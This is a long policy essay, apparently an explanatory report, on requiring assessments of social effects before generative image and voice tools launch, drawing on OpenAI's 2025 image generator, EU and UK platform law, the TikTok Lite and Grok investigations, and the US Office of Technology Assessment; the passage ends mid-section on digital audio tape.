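# Requiring assessment of social effects before generative media tools are released

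## What a pre-release assessment is and what makes it binding

A pre-release assessment is a documented study of a tool's likely effects on people and institutions, finished before the public can use the tool. It is a form of technology assessment, in which analysts try to anticipate what a technology will do to society and report their findings to decision-makers. Kuhlmann, in *Constructive Technology Assessment*, traces this practice to the United States of the late 1960s. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for this work in 1972. Generative media tools are AI systems that create or alter images, audio or video, including the pictures and voices of real people. The most important decision about these tools is whether to launch them, and in what form.

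### A launch in March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave its chatbot, ChatGPT, a new image generator. Users could upload a photograph and ask for a changed version, and the photograph might well show a stranger. OpenAI had to decide whose pictures the system would alter. As the company explained in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it allowed edits to realistic photographs of adults, with filters for erotic, violent and hateful material, and refused edits to realistic photographs of children "at launch". Its older image models had tried to block every picture of a public figure. The new one permitted them unless the person opted out. (A system card is a document in which a developer publishes how it tested a model and what safeguards it added.)

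In July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbade users from editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent. A filter can hardly enforce that rule. OpenAI's upload filter sorted images by whether they showed a realistic adult, a realistic child or no realistic person, so a stranger's photograph would fall in the same group as a friend's.

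OpenAI was able to learn a lot before launch. It used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output, and turned thousands of the resulting conversations into an automated test. With every safeguard on, the system followed OpenAI's policies in 97.1% of cases. The upload filter recognised 97% of the realistic pictures of children in a test set, though about one in five of the images it labelled as such showed something else.

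Some social effects were also predictable, at least in kind. The new generator could put legible text into a realistic picture. About a week after launch, academics warned in UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake?* (2025) of near-perfect counterfeit financial documents, a warning they could have written from the feature list alone.

Nobody had anticipated the scale of the launch. In *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), ChatGPT's head of engineering called it "orders of magnitude larger than anything we've seen so far". A hundred million new users signed up in the first week, and users made 700 million images. One of the most common uses was redrawing photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, a trend that became popular in India. OpenAI had expected users to copy artists and had made the tool refuse requests for the styles of living artists,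 but Fortune (2025) reported that users could imitate Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was still working.

Evidence of fraud took longer to appear. AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among fraudulent documents in 2024 and about 14% in September 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025). By mid-May 2026 the share had reached 70.8%, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. These figures come from one vendor and cover receipts from any AI tool. The 1,471 fakes behind the 70.8% figure totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. AI forgeries may have replaced older kinds, so their share of flagged documents doesn't show whether employers now lose more money overall. But no test in March 2025 could have produced even this limited evidence.

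### Why testing the model is not enough

Developers mostly test whether a model does what their own policies forbid. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI reports giving two models prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Such an image got past every safeguard 1.09% of the time for one model and 1.41% for the other. OpenAI also warns that the models' greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, but it does not estimate how many people those deepfakes would hurt.

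That number cannot be calculated from the failure rate alone. Suppose users make 700 million requests in a week, as many as the images of the 2025 launch, and the system fails on 1.09% of the hostile ones. If one request in 10,000 is hostile, about 760 forbidden images get through. If one in 100 is, about 76,000 do. How many people will try matters most here, but OpenAI cautions that its test prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. Estimating that, and what happens to the person in the picture afterwards, requires other evidence.

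A deeper gap is that testing a tool against a policy takes the policy as given. If the rules allow edits to photographs of adults, a humiliating edit of a stranger counts as a success. Assessing social effects means asking whether the policy is right, and many of those effects come from tools that work exactly as designed. A voice cloner works as designed when it fools a victim's family, and so does an image tool when an illustrator loses commissions to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which listeners took AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also notes that deepfakes may weaken recordings as evidence in court. That harm can reach people who have never used a generator, since a guilty party can call a genuine recording fake.

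Harassment also affects outsiders. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries that Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% said someone had generated non-consensual intimate imagery of them, meaning sexual or intimate pictures made or shared without their agreement. The victims suffer the harm and the developer mostly does not, so the developer has only a weak reason to look for it. There are still few reliable figures on how common and how severe such harm is.

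An assessment should also cover benefits. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, posted on Reservoir Samples the week of the 2025 launch, OpenAI's lead for model behaviour argued that developers fixate on worst cases, undervalue everyday delight and humour, and rarely count what people lose when a company holds a tool back. The argument suits a company that wants to launch, but the loss is real and partly measurable. In OpenAI's red-teaming data, letting the chatbot refuse requests as an extra safeguard raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but cut the share of legitimate requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. Judging what the refused pictures would have been worth to the people who wanted them, and whether the extra protection justified losing them, requires studying people.

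*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates a model's own properties, such as bias in its output or its energy use, from effects on people and society, such as lost trust, inequality and changes in work. The study examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources. It covered only the model's own properties, because the wider effects depend on how people deploy the model. It found that developers' reporting even on these properties was sparse and often superficial.

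### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as saying that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, and the same process makes it hard to dislodge.

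Collingridge's cases included nuclear power, high-rise building and the US space shuttle, which had long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. An image generator on a company's own servers seems much easier to change. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt part of theirs within days of its 2025 launch, while people were using it, so one might expect the dilemma hardly to apply to such tools.

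Rapid adoption makes mistakes harder to correct. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that, for Collingridge, a decision tolerates error when people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and the mistake does little harm in the meantime. ChatGPT's image generator drew a hundred million new users in a week, but the first striking figures on fake receipts came about six months later. By then, a developer can still switch off a feature, but it cannot recall the images, and users will have formed habits around the tool. Competition adds pressure to release quickly, because a company that delays for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

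The difficulty is worse with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. The developer cannot withdraw copies once they have spread, and Bengio and colleagues note that malicious users can bypass the safeguards. Problems with such a model are therefore hard to correct from the day it is released.

To deal with this problem, Collingridge recommended keeping options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning those that are easy to remedy if they prove mistaken. Staged release follows this advice. A developer opens access in steps and uses what it observes at each step to decide on the next. This lets it learn about harms while change is still easy, provided that someone is looking for them and is prepared to stop the release.

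Opening access gradually does not by itself meet that condition. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to serve paying subscribers first and free users later the same day. Demand was too high for that plan, so free access began gradually on 27 March, at a pace set by server load. OpenAI's refusal to edit children's photographs was closer to what Collingridge had in mind, since the company said it would evaluate whether it could safely allow such edits later. Lifting a restriction is easier than imposing one on people who already rely on a feature.

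In some cases, assessors also know more than the dilemma implies. Genus and Stirling point out that, in Collingridge's own view, knowledge of a class of similar decisions can help avoid big mistakes even when knowledge of the particular technology is missing. For example, an assessor of the fifth realistic image generator can study how people misused the previous four.

### The five parts of a mechanism

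Even a good study does not, on its own, oblige anyone to act. A working mechanism needs five parts, and OpenAI's 2025 launch had some version of each.

| Part | What it settles | The March 2025 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which launches or changes someone must assess | OpenAI's framework for severe risks required no new evaluations beyond those for GPT-4o; the company ran other safety tests |
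| Assessor | Who carries out the study, and for whom | OpenAI's staff, with outside red teamers working for OpenAI |
| Method | How the assessor predicts effects | Hostile prompts, tests of filters, measures of bias |
| Consequence | What the result does to the release decision | OpenAI judged the results itself and launched with restrictions |
| Later check | Whether the assessment mattered | OpenAI promised to monitor use and adjust its policies |

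An assessment is binding only if at least one possible result would rule out some release decision, and someone outside the team that wants to launch can enforce that. The power to enforce it can come from law or from a company's own rules, though the company can rewrite its rules. If a law requires only that an assessment be done, the developer has to produce a document but can still launch as planned.

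Most current practice is weak at this point. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI reported how often forbidden images got through but set no rate at which it would have withheld the models. The other parts of an assessment can also fail unnoticed. If the trigger for an assessment is loosely defined, a developer can avoid it by describing a new capability as an update. Monitoring how people use a tool, as OpenAI promised to do, checks the assessment only if someone compares what happened with what the assessors predicted.

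### Release decisions, and what counts as changing one

A developer facing an assessment has four choices: launch the tool as planned, launch it with changes, limit or delay access, or withhold it. Launching with changes means everyone gets a different tool from the one intended, perhaps with a feature missing or an extra filter. Blocking one capability while releasing the rest falls into this category. Limiting or delaying access means fewer people get the tool or they get it later, for example by releasing it only to vetted users or in one country first.

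An assessment has changed a release decision only if the decision would have been different without it. In March 2025, free users of ChatGPT had to wait for the image generator because the servers were full, so that delay does not count, even though it came after OpenAI's safety tests. Likewise, the ban on editing children's photographs counts only if OpenAI would have allowed such editing without the assessment.

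Two of OpenAI's later launches show the difference. In its April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI described asking a bioweapons expert to examine pictures the model had made in response to dangerous requests. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice, and OpenAI "therefore" applied the safeguards it reserves for models with high capability in biology. If that account is right, the assessment changed the launch. In September, the Images 2.5 models fell below the company's threshold for high biological capability, but OpenAI applied the same class of safeguards "regardless", so the result did not affect that decision.

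An assessment may be useful even if it does not change the release decision, since the plan may already have been sound. But if assessments never change a decision over many launches, there is reason to doubt that the process works. The effect of an assessment requirement is hardest to detect when designers drop a feature early because they expect the assessors to object. An outsider can confirm that this happened only if the developer kept a dated record of what it originally planned to launch.

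## Deciding which launches must be assessed: the EU and UK rules

The trigger for an assessment should cover launches that could hurt people without requiring developers to write a study for every bug fix. This has been difficult in American environmental law since 1970, and many of the same problems now arise in EU and UK law on online services.

### The American model

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of likely effects and alternatives before "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The act binds agencies, not companies, but it also covers a private mine or railway that needs a federal permit, because granting the permit is a federal action. Software needs no such permit, so NEPA does not apply to the launch of an image generator.

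Much of the argument is about the word "significantly". For routine actions, such as minor repairs, an agency relies on a standing exemption. In doubtful cases it writes a short assessment, then either publishes a finding of no significant impact, with reasons, or goes on to the full statement. The full statement can take years, so an agency that wants to avoid it has a reason to make its project look small. Opponents can challenge a finding of no significant impact in court.

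One way to do that is to cut the project into pieces. Around 1970, Texas wanted to run an expressway through a chain of parks in San Antonio. The federal transport secretary approved the two ends of the road and left the stretch through the parks for further study. Building both ends would have left little choice about where to put the middle. In 1971 a federal appeals court refused to treat the pieces as separate projects. The White House adopted a general rule against the tactic in 1978, but withdrew it in 2025 along with the rest of its NEPA regulations.

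Even after a full statement, an agency need not choose the less harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court held that NEPA forbids "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. An agency may therefore approve a project that it has publicly predicted will ruin a valley. The act got its force from the risk that a judge would stop the work until the agency had done a better study.

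The Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing a statement of about 3,600 pages. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the board had not adequately studied the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It told judges to defer to agencies on how far a study should reach, and held that the board need not study the effects of separate projects. It also said that a flaw in a statement does not automatically void the approval.

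A similar limit would remove the most important part of an assessment of generative media. Most of the harm from a voice cloner comes from what other people do with it, and a developer could argue that each fraud is someone else's separate act and so falls outside the assessment. A law on these tools would have to explicitly require developers to assess foreseeable misuse.

Researchers disagree about how much difference NEPA has made. In a 1997 study of the act's first 25 years, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees it, found that agencies had begun to look harder at environmental consequences and involve the public in their decisions. But some consulted people only after they had, in practice, already decided. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, the political scientist Serge Taylor argued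 that the act worked through environmental analysts inside the agencies, who gained influence because outside critics could sue.

The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen pointed out in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002) that agencies often shrink a project or promise to limit its damage so that they can find no significant impact and skip the full statement. The threshold can therefore improve projects that never receive a full study. Karkkainen complained, however, that agencies seldom checked afterwards whether the promised measures had worked. This evidence is largely case histories and interviews, and nobody can observe what the agencies would have built without the act.

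### The EU and UK duties

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its assessment duty on very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" arising from the design, functioning or use of the service "and its related systems". The listed risks are broad:

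- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to elections, civic debate and public security;
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Providers of the largest services must carry out this assessment every year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

Article 35 requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, which can include redesigning a feature. Under Article 42, it must send the results to the Commission and its national regulator once the assessment is complete, and publish them later with confidential material removed. The Commission takes these articles to mean that it must receive the report before the launch, but the provider does not have to wait for a reply or get the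 Commission's approval.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to much smaller services. Section 9 covers any regulated "user-to-user" service, one where people can come across what other users post or share. The provider must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, and another before "any significant change" to the service's design or operation. Section 11 creates a similar duty for content harmful to children.

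| | EU: DSA | UK: Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | User-to-user services of any size, with parallel duties for search services |
| Trigger | A function likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks | A "significant change" to design or operation |
| Who first decides that the threshold is met | The provider | The provider |
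| Who can dispute that decision | The Commission | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
| Must the provider send in the report? | Yes | Only if Ofcom formally asks |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

The UK threshold looks easier to meet, since a change can be significant without being critical, but the EU rule covers more kinds of harm. An image tool that weakened trust in election coverage without producing anything illegal could fall under Article 34, but probably not under section 9. Neither provision clearly covers an illustrator's lost commissions.

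Both laws let the company that wants to launch a feature make the first judgement about whether it must be assessed. A US agency must publish its reasons when it finds no significant impact, but neither law expressly requires a company to do so when it decides that a feature falls below the threshold, so a regulator may first hear of the feature when the public does.

The two regulators then start with different information. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, confirmed that assessments are mandatory in the UK but that providers need not submit them unless Ofcom formally asks. Ofcom refused to disclose whether X, formerly Twitter, had submitted one. Some of the most widely used services will also have to publish summaries, a duty Ofcom (2026) expected to begin later in the year.

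Ofcom has found weaknesses in the risk assessments it has requested. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* reports that 69 of the 104 assessments Ofcom reviewed did not name the person responsible. Ofcom also planned to check whether providers assess the risks before adding generative AI features. It judged that Snap's assessment did not accurately represent the risks on the service. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* says the regulator gave the company a last chance to fix the problem instead of opening a formal investigation. Ofcom (2026) announced in January that Snapchat had improved the document. This shows that a regulator can get a company to improve its assessment, but not that Snapchat's product changed as a result.

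### TikTok Lite: a launch without a report

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a new version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme let users earn points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and exchange them for prizes such as Amazon vouchers (Lacourt, 2024, *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*). This is the clearest case so far of a regulator enforcing the DSA's pre-launch duty, although it didn't involve generative media.

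According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), the Commission opened formal proceedings over the programme on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend it. TikTok had not sent the Commission a risk assessment, and the Commission feared that the programme would be addictive, especially for children. On 24 April, the Commission took note of TikTok's decision to suspend the programme voluntarily. TikTok then offered to withdraw it from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme to get around the withdrawal. On 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings began, the Commission made these commitments legally binding and closed the case. It imposed no fine, but any breach of the commitments would now break the DSA and could lead to one.

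The Commission acted impressively fast, but only after TikTok had released the programme without the required assessment and people were already using it. TikTok reversed its decision because it was threatened with suspension, not because of an assessment, which it had not produced. The programme was also fairly easy to give up because it was new and available in only two EU countries.

The missing report still mattered because the Commission could establish within days that it was missing, while proving that the programme harmed users' mental health would have taken far longer. A duty to produce a document can therefore help a regulator stop a product before anyone knows how harmful it is.

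That advantage shrinks once a company submits a report, even a poor one. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024, the same month as the TikTok Lite case. It took more than two and a half years, until 3 December 2026, to reach a preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, and Meta can still contest that view. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the tactics Meta had not sufficiently assessed included AI-generated impersonations of public figures who seemed to have profited from an investment. Evidence suggested that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports.

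Ofcom is also examining the quality of Meta's risk assessments. Its *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), opened on 6 October, covers the company's assessments of both illegal content and risks to children.

### Grok and the investigations of X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Since 2024, X's users have been able to generate text and images with it on the social network, as MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* describes. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to undress and sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and the Commission followed on 26 January.

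The EU case partly concerns the kind of assessment that TikTok had omitted. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's functions and submitted a special report "prior to their deployment", according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The case rests on Articles 34, 35 and 42, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

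X's annual reports don't help its defence. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle examined the three that X had produced before the 2026 edition and found that none mentioned Grok or assessed it as a possible risk (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The third report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, shows how a company can follow an elaborate procedure and still overlook a generative tool in its own product. X (2025) said it had a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact, "in line with the pre-deployment risk assessment duties". It acknowledged that new generative AI models made illegal images more likely, but described those images as content that people might spread on its platform. For child sexual abuse material, it put the probability between "likely" and "almost certain" and judged the harm "not remediable". It then gave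 its own safeguards a strong score, which lowered the remaining risk to "low" and put the problem in its lowest priority tier.

The method was poorly suited to a new feature. X estimated probability from the number of accounts and posts it had already acted against, and reach largely from users' reports, but a feature that nobody has used yet has no such record. X also withheld many of the underlying counts from the public version, so outsiders cannot easily check the scores for existing risks.

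X's 2026 report goes a little further. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X now acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but still presents this mostly as a danger from content made elsewhere. Other companies have begun to look at how people use AI itself. Google, for example, added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

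Vergnolle studied how the companies and products fit together and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, and the DSA does not define "related system". But CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points to a recital in the act under which providers should consider "all the algorithmic systems that may be relevant". Vergnolle's reading seems better, because otherwise a platform could choose what the duty covers, even leaving out a tool that its users operate from inside their feeds.

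It is harder to say when X should have assessed Grok. If X added text, image generation and image editing one at a time, it could have judged each addition too small to be critical. The Commission may have to decide whether to count such additions separately or together, much as the American court did with the road in San Antonio.

Neither regulator has reached a decision. On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the outcome of the EU case as yet to come. In the UK case, Ofcom found that some pornography on X was reaching accounts whose holders had not proved they were adults, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). That problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to concentrate on illegal content and set aside the duties specific to children.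 It made no finding on those duties and may return to them.

Ofcom's investigation of X still covers section 9. The UK duty to assess illegal content took effect in March 2025, after X had begun building Grok into its network, so features that X added later may matter most to the case. To find a breach over one of those features, Ofcom would have to show that adding it was a "significant change" and that X failed to assess it adequately beforehand. Before making that finding, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond.

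UK law also treats the same generator differently depending on where people use it. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the act covers a chatbot, the rules on illegal content generally do not apply to its images unless users can share them with one another or come across them through search. As a result, Ofcom said it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had used proper age checks for pornography. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation of both companies the same day, covering the development of Grok as well as its use.

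The EU has a similar gap. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) notes that the Commission may be able to act against a platform such as X that integrates a generative system, but not necessarily against the system itself. This distinction makes little sense for a victim, because someone can make a humiliating picture in a standalone app and send it to an entire school through private messages. Under either law, the app's developer might never have had to assess that possibility.

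### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, bringing the EU closer to covering a generative tool directly. OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. From then on it must assess systemic risks each year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact. It must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

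It is unclear how far the designation reaches beyond ChatGPT's search function. It is based on 159.1 million monthly EU users of that function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that these are only a fraction of ChatGPT's users, and that the chat function often answers without searching the web. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which would bring it into the assessment. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

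ChatGPT's image generator raises the same problem. People can edit a photograph with it without searching for anything, so OpenAI could argue that it is unrelated to a search engine. The Commission could answer that the generator is in the same product as the search engine and has the same users, and that Article 34 covers related systems. Until the Commission or a court decides, a careful assessor should include the generator rather than leave it out, as X did with Grok.

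The designation also came late. By October 2025 OpenAI had disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly search users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which was already more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission took another ten months to designate the service, partly because it first had to decide whether a chatbot that composes answers counts as a search engine. People will have been using OpenAI's popular image generator, released in March 2025, for almost two years by the time the new duties apply.

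### How to draft a trigger

Anyone drafting a trigger can choose among several kinds, and a developer with a deadline will look for a way around each of them.

A trigger based on capability is the most direct. A rule might require an assessment whenever a tool can alter a realistic photograph of an identifiable person, or copy a particular person's voice from a short recording. Unlike a count of users, it can apply before anyone has used the tool. It also covers small developers, which matters because an app for making sexual images needs few users to do serious damage. (For some capabilities lawmakers may prefer a ban, as the EU did with nudification systems.)

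A definition based on exact technical limits is easy to evade. If the rule covers voice cloning from less than a minute of speech, a company can require 61 seconds of speech. It can also release a weakened version and strengthen it later. The definition should therefore describe what a user can achieve with the tool and give technical limits only as examples. A regulator should be able to update those examples without new legislation.

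User numbers are easier to measure, and they concentrate the burden on companies that can afford it. But they show a service's size only after it has grown. Users of ChatGPT's image generator made 700 million images in its first week, before any monthly average could have reflected its popularity. Companies also supply the counts, and they can define a "user" narrowly or divide a product into several services that each stay below the threshold. A better rule would count everyone who could receive the feature on its first day. A company adding a voice cloner to an app with 200 million users should count all 200 million, however many it expects to try the feature.

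Lawmakers could instead require an assessment when a generator is integrated into a platform, because a generator next to a "post" button lets someone make an abusive image and publish it within seconds. But this rule would not cover standalone apps. A company could avoid it by moving the generator to another subsidiary and connecting the two with a link, or by leaving out public sharing and letting users save the picture and post it themselves. The rule would also miss harms that never pass through a social network, such as forged receipts and phone calls in a cloned voice. Integration works better as an additional reason for an assessment than as the only one.

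A threshold for reassessment can miss a series of small changes. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment when an update reduces people's ability to recognise a tool's fakes by at least five percentage points. If a developer releases five updates that each reduce it by four points, none meets the threshold, but together they reduce it by 20 points. The remedy is to compare each update with the last assessed version rather than the last released one. The second update would then bring the total reduction to eight points and require an assessment.

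The developer could still reset the comparison by producing a quick, superficial assessment after every update. To prevent that, the rule could allow a reset only after an assessment that meets a minimum standard, and require a full assessment at fixed intervals. The rule should also count changes to safeguards and access, because removing a filter, opening a tool to free users or adding a "share" button can change the tool's effects more than a new model does.

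Developers change their products constantly, so a trigger broad enough to require a long study of every change would produce mostly paperwork. NEPA's tiers are a useful precedent: a standing exemption for routine changes, a short screening for doubtful ones and a full assessment for the few that could do serious harm. If a screening ends in a decision not to go further, the developer should write down the reason, date it and send it to the regulator before launch, along with a list of changes since the last full assessment. The regulator would not need to approve each decision, but could check a random sample and compare the rest with complaints as they come in. If a launch went wrong, the regulator would at least know whether the developer had considered the risk and why it had thought the risk too small to study.

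## A public assessment office: what OTA did and why Congress closed it

Under EU and UK law, the company that wants to launch a feature writes the assessment itself. A public body with no commercial interest in the product could write it instead. The US Congress funded such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which opened in 1974 and closed in 1995. OTA advised legislators and had no power over companies, so its history is a poor guide to how a regulator would handle an image generator. But it left a fuller record than most public assessors of what it could find out, how long its work took and how it lost its funding.

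### How the office worked

In the late 1960s, Congress had to vote on missile defences and a supersonic airliner while relying largely on information from the agencies that wanted to build them. Charles Mosher, a Republican, complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave Congress its own experts to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, which members could weigh alongside other considerations before voting.

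A board of twelve members of Congress governed the office, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's general research agency. Six came from each chamber, with the parties equally represented, and the chair alternated between the House and Senate every two years. The board appointed the director and could remove him. Ordinary members of Congress could not request a study, but a committee chair could, for himself or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board.

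Once the board had approved a request, a small staff team ran the study with an advisory panel of people who disagreed about the subject, such as the economists, activists and drug company officials on the panel for a 1993 study of drug prices. Outside reviewers critiqued the draft. The final report set out several options for Congress and the likely results of each, without recommending one. The act barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts relied on existing research, surveys, site visits and interviews.

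OTA was not independent at first, despite its balanced board. Board members placed their own aides on its staff, as The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* recounts. In May 1977 the first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly. A Republican then quit the board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made it a "one-man operation". Kennedy and Daddario both denied that Kennedy had taken control. The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on choosing his own staff. When a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget over this, Peterson replied that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization". The board also stopped choosing the advisory panels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026).

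Accounts of OTA's size and output differ, mostly because their figures cover different things. The figures below come from the two histories and the New York Times report *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995).

| Measure | Figure | What explains the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | About 750 publications | A few hundred were book-length assessments; the rest were background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings |
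| Yearly output | 20 to 30 reports, or about 50 | The higher count probably includes shorter documents |
| Time for a full study | 18 to 24 months | Staff could testify or write interim papers sooner |
| Cost of a study | About $500,000 | This is an estimate for the office's mature years |
| Staff | At most 143 employees, or about 200 people | From 1992 the higher count seems to include contractors |
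| Last full annual budget | $21.3 million, or $22 million | Congress took back $0.7 million during the year |

### Three decisions OTA may have changed

It is hard to establish that Congress would have decided differently without OTA, because legislators hear from many people and rarely say who persuaded them.

Admirers of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) most readily cite its study of lie detectors. In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA whether polygraph tests worked. A few weeks later President Reagan authorised agencies to test employees when they investigated leaks, and the Defense Department proposed routine screening of people with access to the most sensitive secrets. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out that November, nine months after the request. It took less time than a full assessment because it only reviewed existing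 research.

The staff found only four studies relevant to screening, all with serious flaws, and concluded that no evidence established the test's validity for that use. In criminal investigations the test did better than chance, but the share of guilty people it caught ranged from about 35% to 100% across studies. The Office of Technology Assessment also explained why screening is especially hazardous. If one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is 99% accurate, it will probably catch the leaker but will also accuse about ten innocent people. The same arithmetic applies to a filter that looks for a few abusive requests among millions of harmless ones.

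In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. The New Atlantis attributes the act "in no small part" to OTA's findings. The connection is plausible but looser than that suggests, because OTA had studied testing by the federal government, which the act exempts. The committee that asked for the study had also concluded in 1965, and again in 1976, that the evidence for polygraphs was inadequate, so OTA probably strengthened a view the committee already held.

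The evidence is weaker for synthetic fuels. In 1980, after two oil shocks, Congress set up a corporation to subsidise oil substitutes made from coal and shale. The law's target was the equivalent of two million barrels of oil a day by 1992. In a 1982 report that compared these fuels with more efficient cars, OTA doubted that a new industry could grow that fast. Congress abolished the corporation in 1986, and some of OTA's supporters later credited the office with the savings. But Congress had enough reason to close the corporation without OTA, because oil had become much cheaper, the corporation had had a string of management scandals, and the Reagan administration had never liked it.

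In 1994 OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion over five years on new computers. It judged the upgrade sound but found that the agency had not worked out how the computers would improve its service. According to The New Atlantis, Congress then used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars. This is the most direct link of the three, because the report covered a single purchase and Congress acted on that purchase. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had already pointed out problems with the plan. It is also unclear how much of the money Congress saved for good and how much it spent later. If Congress permanently saved even a tenth of $300 million because of OTA's report, that would have paid for OTA for more than a year.

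### Home copying, the nearest case to a generative tool

In 1986 Japanese and European manufacturers announced that they would sell digital audio tape recorders to American consumers. Music lost quality each time it was copied between ordinary cassettes, but a digital recorder could copy it repeatedly with almost no loss. Record companies feared that home copying would hurt their sales. As with image generators, the concern was how customers would use the product.

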